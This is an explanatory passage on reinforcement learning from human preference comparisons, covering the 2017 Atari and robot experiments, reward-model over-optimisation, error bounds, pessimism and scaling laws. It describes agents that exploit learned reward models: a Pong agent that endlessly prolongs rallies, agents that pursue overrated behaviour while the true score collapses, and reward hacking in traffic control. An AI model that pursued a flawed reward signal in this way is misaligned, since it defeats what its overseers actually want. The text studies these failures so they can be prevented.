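Suppose the networks' predictions are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 for one pair of clips, and 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 for another. Both sets average 0.5, so a single network with that prediction would rate the clips in each pair as equally good. The variance is 0.107 for the first pair and zero for the second. At least one network is badly wrong about the first pair, and a human's answer helps show which. The networks agree that the clips in the second pair are about equally good, so an answer would probably change little. Christiano and colleagues call choosing pairs by variance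 a crude approximation. Ideally, they would have picked the pair whose answer was expected to be most useful, but that is harder to calculate.

### Reward scale and labelling rate

Refitting the reward model could arbitrarily make all predicted rewards larger or smaller, which would disturb the agent because the size of each policy update depends on the size of the rewards. This is prevented by rescaling the rewards to a fixed standard deviation, which was 1 for the robots and 0.05 for Atari. Ibarz and colleagues also used 0.05, which they chose by experiment, and warn that deep reinforcement learning is very sensitive to this setting.

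People answer fewer questions as training goes on. After $T$ frames of a robot task, the labelling rate is proportional to

$$\frac{2{,}000{,}000}{T + 2{,}000{,}000}$$

The labeling rate halves after 2 million frames and falls to a fifth after 8 million. For Atari, it halves after 5 million. The schedule is a compromise between having a good reward model early and correcting it later, when the agent reaches new situations. The team could follow it only roughly with human contractors, because the contractors worked at uneven speeds.

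Old comparisons can also outweigh new ones. The Atari reward models trained only on the latest 3,000 labels, so by the end of a run with 5,500 labels, the first 2,500 were no longer used.

### The 2017 experiments

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games with known reward functions, which they hid from the agents that learned from comparisons. They compared agents trained on human comparisons, on synthetic comparisons from a program that always picked the clip with the higher true reward, and on the true reward. They then taught agents three behaviours for which no reward function existed.

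| Task | Human comparisons | Who judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight robot tasks | 700 each | Contractors; an author for two tasks | Close to training on the true reward |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 each | Contractors | From failure to better than the true reward |
| Hopper backflip | 900 | The authors | Repeated flips, landing upright |
| Half-Cheetah robot on one leg | 800 | The authors | Moved forward on one leg |
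| Driving level with other cars in Enduro | 1,300 | The authors | Almost level for much of the time |

The contractors knew nothing about the method. For each robot task, they received a short description and some rules. For ordinary Hopper, the rules were to judge first by movement to the right and to use height to break ties. Each answer took 3 to 5 seconds on average, so 700 answers took 35 minutes to an hour. The 900 answers for the backflip also took less than an hour, but came from people who had designed the method.

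On the robot tasks, human labels were between half as efficient as synthetic ones and equally efficient, so 700 human answers were at worst about as useful as 350 error-free ones. Human labels did clearly better than synthetic ones only for a robot called Ant. The instructions told contractors to prefer an Ant that was standing upright, and this turned out to be a useful intermediate goal.

Results were more mixed in Atari. With only 3,300 comparisons, synthetic labels matched or came close to the true reward in BeamRider and Pong, but they never caught up in Breakout and Space Invaders. Human labels did about as well as the same number of synthetic labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40 per cent fewer synthetic labels. With human labels, the agent never got past the first level of Q\*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In Enduro, a racing game,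 human labels beat the true reward. An agent exploring at random rarely overtakes another car, so it rarely earns points, but the contractors rewarded any progress towards overtaking. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) reports that this agent eventually played better than people do.

These comparisons are less certain than they appear because every result with human labels comes from a single run. The repeated runs, five for the robot tasks and three for Atari, all used synthetic labels or the true reward.

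The advantage of human judgment looks less general in a follow-up by Ibarz and colleagues, which used up to 6,800 comparisons on each of nine Atari games and also gave the agent recordings of an expert player. Human labels did better than synthetic ones only in BeamRider, and clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. The human judges had again tried to reward promising behaviour, such as exploring in a particular direction, but some agents kept repeating that behaviour and never moved on. Rewarding intermediate steps therefore helps when those steps lead towards the goal, as in Enduro, but it can also teach the agent to pursue the steps instead of the goal.

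Christiano and colleagues estimated in 2017 that 5,000 human labels took about five hours, which cost $36 at the US minimum wage, while a day of computing for one Atari run cost about $25. They concluded that using even fewer labels would save little. However, Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, describe 5,500 labels per policy as a large amount, and note that most research on preference learning for robots now uses synthetic labels because human ones cost too much.

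### Few labels, many trajectories

The Atari runs show how much behaviour lay behind those labels. Each comparison involved two clips of 25 steps, so 5,500 comparisons covered

$$5{,}500 \times 2 \times 25 = 275{,}000 \text{ steps}$$

The agent took 50 million steps, so people judged at most about 0.55 per cent of its behaviour. This is consistent with *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, which reports a share below 1 per cent. The conference's page for the paper gives about 0.1 per cent, but that would be only 1,000 comparisons in a 50-million-step run.

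The other 99.45 per cent of the steps were still necessary because the policy practised on all 50 million, using predicted rewards. The later clips also depended on this practice, since the agent needed it to produce better play.

At 15 steps per second, 50 million steps amount to 926 hours, or more than 38 days, of continuous play. A simulator produced these steps in about a day, but a real car driven for two hours a day would take 463 days to record the same number. Christiano and colleagues reduced the human feedback needed by a factor of roughly 1,000 without reducing the amount of experience the agent needed.

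### Removing one part at a time

Christiano and colleagues tested which parts of their method mattered by removing or replacing them one at a time and retraining with synthetic labels. Choosing pairs at random instead of by disagreement made less difference than one might expect, and on some tasks it worked better. Ibarz and colleagues found that choosing by disagreement was no better than random choice in their Atari experiments and slowed training, so they dropped it. The case for this part of the 2017 method is therefore weak, although later methods for choosing questions have done better.

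Replacing clips with single frames clearly worsened results on the robot tasks, the only ones where the team tried it. Matching the original results would have taken many more comparisons. Longer clips gave more information per comparison but less per frame. Because people need a moment to understand any scene, cutting clips to less than one or two seconds saved almost no human time. Above that length, longer clips took longer to judge, and the team chose clip lengths near that point.

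In another test, the reward model learned from each clip's true total reward instead of from comparisons. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, probably because rewards there vary greatly in size, which makes the exact totals hard to predict. In Atari, where the team reduced rewards to little more than their sign, neither method was consistently better.

One test collected all the labels at the start of training. The reward model then learned only part of the true reward, and the agent sometimes behaved strangely. In Pong, a simple video game version of table tennis, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, so they repeated the same rally endlessly.

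### Why the Pong agent stopped trying to win

A Pong beginner that moves at random loses most points, so clips of its play show few won points. Suppose that a reward model trained on these clips learns a reward of −1 for losing a point and 0 for winning one. An agent that wins ten points and loses two has a true return of +8 but a predicted return of −2. An endless rally has a predicted return of 0, so an agent that maximizes predicted return would prolong the rally instead of trying to win. The reward model may make this error and still rank the beginner's clips almost perfectly, because so few of them show a won point.

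The labelled clips now have poor coverage of the new policy's behaviour, meaning that few of them resemble what the agent does. Leike, Martic and Legg add that the reward model then has to estimate rewards for situations without any feedback, and may estimate them too high. Training makes this problem worse because the agent tries many behaviours and moves towards whichever has the highest predicted reward. If one unfamiliar behaviour in a hundred receives a mistakenly high reward, the agent is likely to end up with that one, so over-optimisation can occur even when the average error is small.

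The Atari agents in this test had problems because they lacked labels on later behaviour. Nobody could have collected those labels in advance, because the trajectories did not exist yet. The number of labels was not the cause, since the agents had 5,000 at the start, compared with 5,500 spread over a normal run.

Ibarz and colleagues showed that even the labels from a complete, successful run may not be enough to train a new agent well. They froze the reward model from their best run of each game and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent never did significantly better than agents trained together with their reward model. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye it did much worse, with the predicted reward rising sharply while the true score collapsed. The original labels covered mainly what the first agent did, and the new agent found other behaviour that the reward model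 overrated. When people kept labelling during training, they soon saw clips of such behaviour and marked them down, which corrected the reward model.

This correction works better for rewards that are too high than for rewards that are too low. The agent seeks out behaviour that the reward model overrates, so people see it in clips, but behaviour that the model underrates may never appear again. The reward model also cannot learn about situations that the agent never reaches. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, which require long exploration, agents made no progress from comparisons alone. Ibarz and colleagues had to start them with recordings of the expert, which supplied trajectories that more labelling could not have produced.

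### The same problem in language models

Training a language model from comparisons follows the same steps. The model writes two answers to a prompt, a person picks the better one, and a reward model learns to score answers. Reinforcement learning then changes the model's answers, which gradually become less like the ones people compared.

Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, point to an earlier experiment in which the trained model was, on average, more than $e^{25}$ times as likely to produce a given answer as the original model had been. That is a factor of about 72 billion, but it does not require a dramatic change in style. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its words or word fragments. If each of 250 fragments becomes 10.5 per cent more likely, the product grows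 by about $e^{25}$. Ye and colleagues prove an upper limit on the remaining error when all comparisons come from a fixed dataset:

$$\text{error} \le 4\beta\sqrt{\frac{C}{n}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of comparisons, $\beta$ depends on how many preference models the learner considers possible, and $C$ measures how poorly the data cover the best policy's answers. If $C$ is 100 times larger, the same guarantee requires 100 times as many comparisons. Ye and colleagues conclude that a fixed dataset is unlikely to be enough to find the best policy for a language model. The formula gives only an upper limit, so the actual error may be much smaller.

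Reward models do fail on unfamiliar answers in practice. *Investigating on RLHF methodology* (2024) describes a reward model trained on answers from several language models, including GPT-4 and Llama. On pairs of answers from the model the team wanted to train, the reward model agreed with human judges only 56 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing.

#### New comparisons in rounds

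The usual remedy is a slower version of the 2017 loop. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), researchers collected comparisons on their latest models, added them to the existing data, and trained new reward models and then new policies. They expected the better models to produce more high-quality answers, which the reward model needed in order to learn finer distinctions. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting models to those trained on the original data alone. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports a pace of roughly one round a week.

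Meta used the same approach for its Llama 2 model, with 14 weekly batches of comparisons. As the model improved, its answers became more similar in quality, and *Llama 2* (2023) reports a sharp rise in the share of pairs that people judged almost equal. New comparisons therefore become harder to make just as they become necessary. Old comparisons can also become less useful. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that when Meta trained the part of Llama 3 that interprets images, it kept only recent batches and discarded those from models that had become too different.

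Working in rounds is also hard to schedule. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a typical contract in which a supplier reserves workers well in advance, then delivers comparisons weekly for six weeks. A team whose model is not ready still has to collect data on it, and the data may be out of date before the team can use it. Lambert also cautions that the need for comparisons on the current model is not well documented, although several leading developers have trained in repeated rounds.

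Even with fresh data, training too long on one reward model can make the agent worse. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of a Meta chatbot, with new preference data for each. In tests with users, seven of the eight versions released after the public launch improved engagement, the company's measure of success. The exception was version 12, which reduced use per active user by 2.9 per cent. The reward model had scored its answers above the previous version's on 70.7 per cent of prompts from users, an unusually high figure, but on only 43.7 per cent of prompts from internal testers. The team has since treated a reward-model win rate above 65 per cent as a warning that training has gone too far. The next three versions stayed below that rate and improved engagement again.

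#### How often to collect new comparisons

Most projects still collect their comparisons once, from fixed models, according to *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025). Experiments suggest that collecting new comparisons during training works better. Ye and colleagues found that a language model trained in three rounds beat one trained on a fixed dataset in 78 per cent of comparisons judged by a program. But the training in rounds also used more answers per prompt, so fresh data may not explain the whole difference.

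*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) tested different update intervals on a model with 9 billion parameters, again with a program as the judge. One version collected all its comparisons at the start, another retrained after every 25,600 comparisons, and a third updated both the reward model and the language model after every 64. More frequent updates worked better. In earlier attempts at continuous updating, performance had tended to improve for a while and then collapse. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive constant to the training signal for every answer.

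The best version also chose pairs by how much the networks in an ensemble disagreed, as in 2017, but it used 100 small networks. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, it matched a model trained on 200,000 comparisons collected at the start. Both fresh data and better-chosen pairs contributed to this result. A program judged the comparisons, and human judges might be less consistent.

Updating the model continuously reduced the number of labels much more than the number of answers. For each comparison, the model wrote 16 answers to choose a pair from and another 16 to train on. If the best version did the same, its 20,000 comparisons required about 640,000 answers. Training on 200,000 comparisons collected at the start required 800,000 answers, half for comparison and half for training. The new method therefore used a tenth of the labels but about four-fifths as many answers.

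## How many comparisons a reward model needs

Teaching a backflip took 900 comparisons, an Atari game took 5,500, and the language model in the last experiment needed between 20,000 and 200,000. No formula gives the right number in advance, but theory and experiments explain why it varies so much. One reason is that a single answer provides very little information.

### What one answer can reveal

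A choice between two clips carries at most one bit of information because it has two possible outcomes, and this sets a lower bound on the number of comparisons any method needs. *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* (2011) derives the bound for a person who ranks $n$ items by how close they come to an ideal, where the items differ in $k$ respects. There are about $n^{2k}$ possible rankings, so finding the right one takes at least about $2k \log_2 n$ comparisons. For 1,000 clips, that is about 20 comparisons if the clips differ in one respect and about 40 if they differ in two. A binary search reaches the bound when the clips differ in one respect, but when they differ in two, some arrangements of the clips require at least 999 comparisons.

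Most answers carry much less than one bit. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) gives a formula for the expected information, based on several candidate reward functions that all fit the answers so far:

$$I = H(\text{average prediction}) - \text{average of } H(\text{each prediction})$$

A prediction $q$ is the probability that the person will pick clip A, and $H(q) = -q\log_2 q - (1-q)\log_2(1-q)$ measures the outcome's uncertainty in bits. The table applies the formula to two equally likely candidates, using the Bradley-Terry model.

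| A's lead, first candidate | A's lead, second candidate | Expected information |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | −5 | 0.94 bits |
| 1 | −1 | 0.16 bits |
| 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, the candidates rank the clips differently, but people pick the worse clip 27 per cent of the time when the lead is only 1, so one answer is weak evidence for either candidate. In the third row, both candidates predict the same answer, and in the last row both give each clip a 50 per cent chance of being picked, so the answer in either row can't help choose between the candidates.

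Answers also tend to become less informative as the reward model improves, as *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (2020) points out, because the model can predict more of them. For rewards that are weighted sums of features, *Improving through Interaction* (2026) shows that a good question compares two clips that have equal scores under the current estimate but differ as much as possible in their features. If the estimate for Hopper so far rewards only height, a useful pair would be two equally high jumps, one with a full rotation and one with none.

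### Which step earned the preference

Even a full bit from a comparison describes only the sum of the rewards in a clip. The 900 backflip comparisons carried at most 900 bits, and their clips contained between 27,000 and 108,000 steps, at 10 to 40 steps per second. That is at most one bit for every 30 to 120 steps. The learner has to work out which steps made the person prefer the clip, which is called the credit assignment problem.

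Longer clips make it harder to learn what a single moment is worth. Suppose an upright landing is worth 2, and each clip also contains other moments whose values vary at random with a standard deviation of 1. Only one of the two clips has an upright landing, and the judge always picks the clip with the higher total. With one other moment in each clip, the clip with the landing wins 92 per cent of the time. With 16 other moments it wins 64 per cent of the time, and with 100 it wins 56 per cent. If the reward model has not yet learned what the other moments are worth, it needs roughly nine times as many pairs to detect the landing's effect with 16 other moments in each clip as with one.

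Longer clips, however, leave the person less to guess about what happens next. A whole trajectory of the car speeding towards a brick wall, for example, would include the crash. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) compares whole trajectories instead of short segments because a wrong assumption about how people judge segments would distort the reward. Partial return and regret rank two trajectories identically if both start in the same situation and run to the end, and chance plays no part. Whole trajectories therefore make it clearer what the person was judging, but they make it harder to locate the reward than short clips do.

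### An error bound for simple rewards

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove how quickly the error shrinks when the reward is a weighted sum of $p$ known features:

$$r(s,a) = w_1 f_1(s,a) + w_2 f_2(s,a) + \cdots + w_p f_p(s,a)$$

For Hopper, the features might be height, speed of rotation and effort. In the simplest version, people compare two single actions, and the learner fits the weights with the usual cross-entropy loss. Let $E$ be the typical error in the predicted lead of one option over the other, or more exactly the root-mean-square error over the pairs that people compared. If those pairs between them vary in every feature that matters, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

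$$E \le \frac{C}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{p + \log(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of comparisons. The proof does not give a value for the constant $C$, so the formula cannot turn a desired accuracy into a number of comparisons. It can only show how the number changes with the task. Ignoring the small term $\log(1/\delta)$, the error is proportional to $\sqrt{p/n}$.

| Features | Comparisons | $\sqrt{p/n}$ |
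|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 4,000 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 0.10 |

Halving the error takes four times as many comparisons, and a reward with a hundred times as many features takes a hundred times as many. With 100 features, raising the probability that the bound holds from 95 to 99.9 per cent takes only about 4 per cent more comparisons.

The remaining term, $\gamma$, is the slope of the logistic curve at the largest lead $M$ that any pair could have:

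$$\gamma = \frac{1}{2 + e^{M} + e^{-M}}$$

$\gamma$ is 0.197 for a largest lead of 1 and 0.0066 for a largest lead of 5. The required number of comparisons grows with $1/\gamma^2$, so the second case needs about 875 times as many for the same guarantee. The paper's lemma has half this exponent, but its proof supports only the full one. When one option leads by 5, people almost always pick it, so their answers hardly show whether the lead is 5 or 7. The factor of 875 is a worst case, since most pairs have much smaller leads than the largest possible.

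The same argument applies to whole trajectories if the features of their steps are summed, but the largest possible lead then grows with length. If each step can add 0.1 to the lead, a 10-step clip can reach a lead of 1 and a 50-step clip a lead of 5, which again gives the factor of 875. Longer clips actually need fewer comparisons than this factor implies, because their summed features also differ more, so each comparison provides more information about the weights.

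The number of comparisons needed grows with the number of unknown features, so it helps to specify part of the reward in advance. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill start from a hand-written reward and use comparisons only to learn a correction to it. For example, a reward for average traffic speed can lead cars to block the on-ramps of a highway, but correcting the reward for a few kinds of step may be enough to fix this. In their tests on tasks known for reward hacking, learning a correction took substantially fewer comparisons than learning the whole reward.

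A person can also rank several items at once. There are 24 ways to rank four items, so a ranking carries up to 4.6 bits. To train InstructGPT, an early language model trained on human preferences, OpenAI split each ranking into pairs, so four items gave six pairs. Together, the six pairs contain at most 4.6 bits, because some of the answers follow from others. Zhu and colleagues show that splitting the ranking leads to the right weights, but fitting it as a whole is more efficient in the long run. In their simulation with three features, the advantage was larger for rankings of nine items than for rankings of four. Nine may be too many for people, however, since earlier research they cite recommends ranking no more than seven.

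### Why a good average fit can give a bad policy

The error $E$ is an average over the pairs that people compared, but a policy may choose something that rarely appeared in those pairs. Zhu and colleagues give a four-action example in which this problem remains no matter how much data there is. The true weights are −1 for the first feature and 0.1 for the second, so D is the best action.

| Action | First feature | Second feature | True reward | Estimate after one unlucky answer | Estimate minus penalty |
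|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | −0.9 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| B | 1 | 0 | −1.0 | 1.4 | −0.6 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.08 |

Suppose people compare A with B 9,999 times and B with C once. A and B differ only in the second feature, so the 9,999 answers give an accurate weight for it. The weight of the first feature depends entirely on the single comparison of B with C. C is better by 1, but under the Bradley-Terry model people still pick B 27 per cent of the time. If they do, the first feature gets a positive weight, and only the method's limit on the size of the weights keeps it to about 1.4. The learner then chooses A, which is worse than D by 1.

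A million more comparisons of A with B would not bring the average loss below about 0.27. Zhu and colleagues prove a weaker lower bound of 0.1. The fit still looks excellent because the first weight, though wrong by 2.4, affects only one pair in 10,000 and so contributes about 0.024 to $E$.

#### What pessimism repairs

The remedy is pessimism, which means subtracting a penalty from each estimated reward, with a larger penalty when less data supports the estimate. A feature that varies in $m$ comparisons receives a penalty of about $c/\sqrt{m}$, where $c$ depends on how cautious the designer wants to be. The last column of the table uses $c = 2$. The first feature varies in only one comparison, so its penalty is 2, while the second feature's penalty is about 0.02. A and B now look bad, and the learner correctly chooses D.

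None of the comparisons included D. The learner can judge it only because D has the same second feature as A. For good coverage, then, the data need to contain the relevant features, but not necessarily the action itself.

Zhu and colleagues prove that the pessimistic policy falls short of the best policy by no more than the error bound multiplied by a coverage term, which is larger when the comparisons cover the best policy's features poorly. If the feature that makes the best policy good varies in only one comparison out of 100, the term is about 10, and the same guarantee takes 100 times as many comparisons. They also prove that, in the worst case, no method can improve on this dependence on coverage and the numbers of features and comparisons by more than a constant factor.

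A simulation of the four-action example used between 10 and 500 comparisons, with each run repeated 100 times. With more comparisons, the average error fell steadily and the pessimistic policy kept improving, but the ordinary policy remained poor.

With pessimism, the data need to cover only good behaviour, not every bad action that a policy might try. But pessimism cannot replace missing trajectories. If none of Hopper's clips contains anything like a backflip, pessimism can stop the agent from pursuing a fall that the reward model scores too highly, but the agent still cannot learn from it that a flip would be better. More labels on the same clips would not help either, as with the Pong agents that had all their labels at the start.

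#### Pessimism in practice

The penalty requires a calculation over all the features, which is not directly possible when the reward model is a neural network. In *OPRIDE*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) approximate it for robots that learn from a fixed set of recorded trajectories. They train several networks to predict future rewards and lower the discount factor in situations where the predictions differ most, so that uncertain future rewards count for less. They argue that preference learning is especially prone to over-optimisation because the answers are binary and few.

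With carefully chosen questions, their method needed as few as ten comparisons per task to give good results on Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. Ten were enough only because a dataset of trajectories already existed, so the comparisons were used to identify the right behaviour in that dataset rather than to guide the agent towards behaviour it had never tried.

### The best case for simple rewards

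If people could say exactly how strongly they prefer one trajectory to another, a reward model would need far less data. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) proves that comparisons among $p+1$ well-chosen trajectories can then determine a reward with $p$ features exactly. Each answer is the preference probability that the Bradley-Terry model would give, which the learner can convert into the exact difference between the two returns. Each difference gives one equation for the unknown weights.

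For example, suppose a driver's reward depends only on fuel and travel time, so $p = 2$ and three routes are enough.

| Route | Fuel | Time | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 3 | −3.5 |
| Y | 2 | 1 | −2.0 |
| Z | 4 | 1 | −3.0 |

Two answers from the driver determine the weights for both fuel and time. The driver prefers Y to Z with a strength of 0.731, which corresponds to a lead of 1. Y uses 2 units less fuel and takes the same time, so each unit of fuel must be worth −0.5. The driver prefers Y to X with a strength of 0.818, which corresponds to a lead of 1.5. Y uses one more unit of fuel than X, which reduces its lead by 0.5, so the 2 units of time it saves must be worth 2, or −1 for each unit of time spent.

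The routes must give two different equations. If Z's fuel and time were halfway between those of X and Y, the second equation would repeat the first. The driver's answers must also be very accurate, because an answer of 0.75 instead of 0.818 would change the estimated weight for time from −1 to −0.8. With ordinary comparisons, the driver would say only that Y is better than X and Z, and many weights would fit those answers.

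Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues expect practical datasets to be much larger, because a researcher usually doesn't know whether the reward is a weighted sum of the features or how to choose the trajectories. In their simulation of route choice in Shanghai, the reward had three features, so four routes could have been enough. They used 7,000 comparisons drawn from 2,500 routes for each of the three values they wanted to learn, such as comfort, and the learned rewards ranked every pair of test routes correctly. For a simulated firefighter, whose rewards followed more complicated rules, they used 10,000 comparisons from 9,000 trajectories, and more than 98 per cent of the rankings were correct. In both cases, a program supplied the exact answers. They did not report results for smaller datasets, so these figures do not show how many comparisons the tasks required.

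### Where the theory stops for neural networks

Both results assume that the features are known and fixed, but a neural network learns its features during training. For language models, Zhu and colleagues treat every layer except the last as frozen, although InstructGPT's developers could also adjust the earlier layers. When the reward is not a weighted sum of the features, the error bound has an extra term that does not shrink with more comparisons. Zhu and colleagues leave open whether a better proof could remove this term, which is a limit of the proof and does not mean that neural networks must fail. They also show that, with unlimited data, the true reward function still gives the lowest possible loss.

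The number of weights in a network is not a good substitute for $p$ either. If each weight counted as a feature, a reward model with 0.6 billion weights would need 60 billion comparisons at the rate in the first row of the earlier table, which is 100 per feature. Such models learn useful rewards from thousands. One reason is that developers start from a network already trained on large amounts of text, so the comparisons mainly have to show which of its existing features people care about. Zhu and colleagues suggest that meaningful answers vary in far fewer ways than the full set of features allows.

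The theory therefore explains the direction of the effects but cannot predict how many comparisons a neural network will need. Researchers have had to measure this number by training many reward models on datasets of different sizes.

### What too little data costs

A reward model trained on too few comparisons makes larger errors, and an agent that searches for the highest predicted reward will find them. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) first carefully measured the resulting damage in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They needed far more judgments than people could affordably provide, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. They called it the gold model and treated its scores as the true reward. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers from a language model, and the researchers used 90,000 of them to train smaller reward models with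 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

They then optimised the language model's answers against each small reward model and checked the results with the gold model. They did this with reinforcement learning and with best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the language model writes $n$ answers and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. At first both models' scores rose, but later the small reward model's score kept rising while the gold model's fell.

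#### The shape of the curve

To measure how far a policy had moved, Gao and colleagues used the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the logarithm of how many times likelier the new policy makes an answer than the original policy did, averaged over the new policy's answers. The language model in the previous section that made its answers $e^{25}$ times as likely had a KL divergence of 25. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, the true reward gained follows these formulas:

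$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model, the data and the optimisation method. If $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$ for best-of-$n$ sampling, the gain peaks at 1 when $d = 2$, which corresponds to choosing from about 150 answers. The gain falls back to zero if optimisation continues to $d = 4$. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

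Random errors in the reward model explain part of this. Suppose the predicted reward is the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. An answer with a predicted reward 3 above the mean then has a true reward only 1.5 above the mean on average, because noise accounts for the other half. Such noise makes the true reward rise more slowly than the predicted reward but cannot make the true reward fall, so Gao and colleagues conclude that something else must also be happening. A plausible cause is that the training data covers the optimised policy's answers poorly.

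#### The effect of more comparisons

With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Above that number, they all improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster. Gao and colleagues also checked whether the small datasets had given the model too little training. Training on the same comparisons four times instead of once did not change the true reward, but training once on four times as many comparisons raised it substantially.

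The 2,000-comparison threshold is specific to this experiment. Hopper learned its backflip from 900 comparisons, and Gao and colleagues mention unpublished results at OpenAI in which larger reward models needed less data to start improving.

Gao and colleagues also tested a common safeguard, which subtracts from the reward a penalty that grows with the KL divergence. Zhu and colleagues regard such penalties as a form of pessimism, because they keep the policy close to behaviour that the data cover. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the penalty had the same effect on the true reward as stopping training early. At any KL divergence, the true reward was no higher with the penalty than without it. They caution that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

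Over-optimisation also occurs in methods that train a language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the formula for over-optimisation in reinforcement learning also describes these methods well. It measures quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers to those in the dataset.

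### From 600 to 300,000 comparisons

Gao and colleagues found that more data helped, but they found no simple law for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, used a similar design and newer models to look for one. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and the reward models trained on its comparisons had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. A language model wrote 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and the gold model compared them in 300 pairs per prompt, with each answer in only one pair. The datasets ranged from 600 to 300,000 comparisons.

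To test each reward model, they used 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each. The reward model picked the best of $N$ answers, and the researchers recorded the highest true reward that it reached at any $N$. This measures what a dataset can achieve if the optimisation stops at the right point. The peak gain closely followed

$$\text{peak gain} = a + b\sqrt{\log M}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the results. For the smallest reward model, this formula explained 99.2 per cent of the variation between datasets, compared with 80.3 per cent for a formula based on $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1 per cent for a straight line.

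The square root of a logarithm grows very slowly. The table shows how much of the total improvement between 600 and 300,000 comparisons each dataset size achieves, as calculated from the formula.

| Comparisons | Share of the improvement |
|---|---|
| 600 | 0% |
| 6,000 | 41% |
| 10,300 | 50% |
| 60,000 | 77% |
| 300,000 | 100% |

The first 10,300 comparisons, about 3 per cent of the data, provide half the improvement. If the formula continued to hold, gaining the same improvement again would take about 1.2 billion comparisons, although no experiment has come near that size.

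The result held for all three model sizes. It also held, with a slightly looser fit, when realistic noise changed 33.6 per cent of the gold model's labels. A formula based on $\log M$ without the square root did almost as well for the smallest model, and slightly better with noisy labels. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that returns diminish roughly logarithmically, but weaker evidence for the exact formula.

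#### Why the returns diminish

Aouad and colleagues explain the law by treating the task as a search for the best item in a large collection. Suppose that the true rewards of all possible answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The best of 100 random answers is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 10,000 is only about 3.9 above it. Since $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, they prove that

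$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2qM)\}}$$

where $K$ is the allowed KL divergence and $q$ is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms in the brackets sets the limit. If $K$ is the smaller one, the policy has not yet made full use of the comparisons. If it is much the larger, further optimisation mostly exploits errors in the reward model. Ten times as many comparisons justify raising $K$ by $\log 10$, or about 2.3. In best-of-$N$ sampling, that means choosing from about ten times as many answers.

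This result is consistent with the bound for simple rewards, in which four times the data halves the error, because the two measure different things. Zhu and colleagues measure how far a policy falls short of a fixed best policy, a gap that can close quickly. Aouad and colleagues measure how far a policy rises above the average answer when there are always rarer and better answers to find. A team can therefore learn fairly early, and accurately, what people want, but still gain only slowly from searching for more exceptional behaviour.

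The explanation is less certain than the measurements. In the theory, knowing the reward of one answer does not help predict the reward of another, but the reward models in the experiment had to generalise from the training prompts to 128 new ones. The true rewards were also not normally distributed for any of the four prompts that the researchers examined.

Some of the improvement in this experiment may come from the greater variety of prompts rather than the number of comparisons. Each prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so the dataset of 600 covered only two prompts, while the largest covered 1,000 prompts. The experiment is also limited because no people took part, and the researchers selected or reweighted existing answers without training a new policy.

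#### Using each trajectory more than once

Because every answer appeared in only one pair, 300,000 comparisons required 600,000 answers. In their proof, Aouad and colleagues instead pair every answer with every other, so 300,000 comparisons require only about 775 answers. For large datasets, the guaranteed gain is within a factor of about $\sqrt{2}$ of the theoretical maximum, even with noisy labels.

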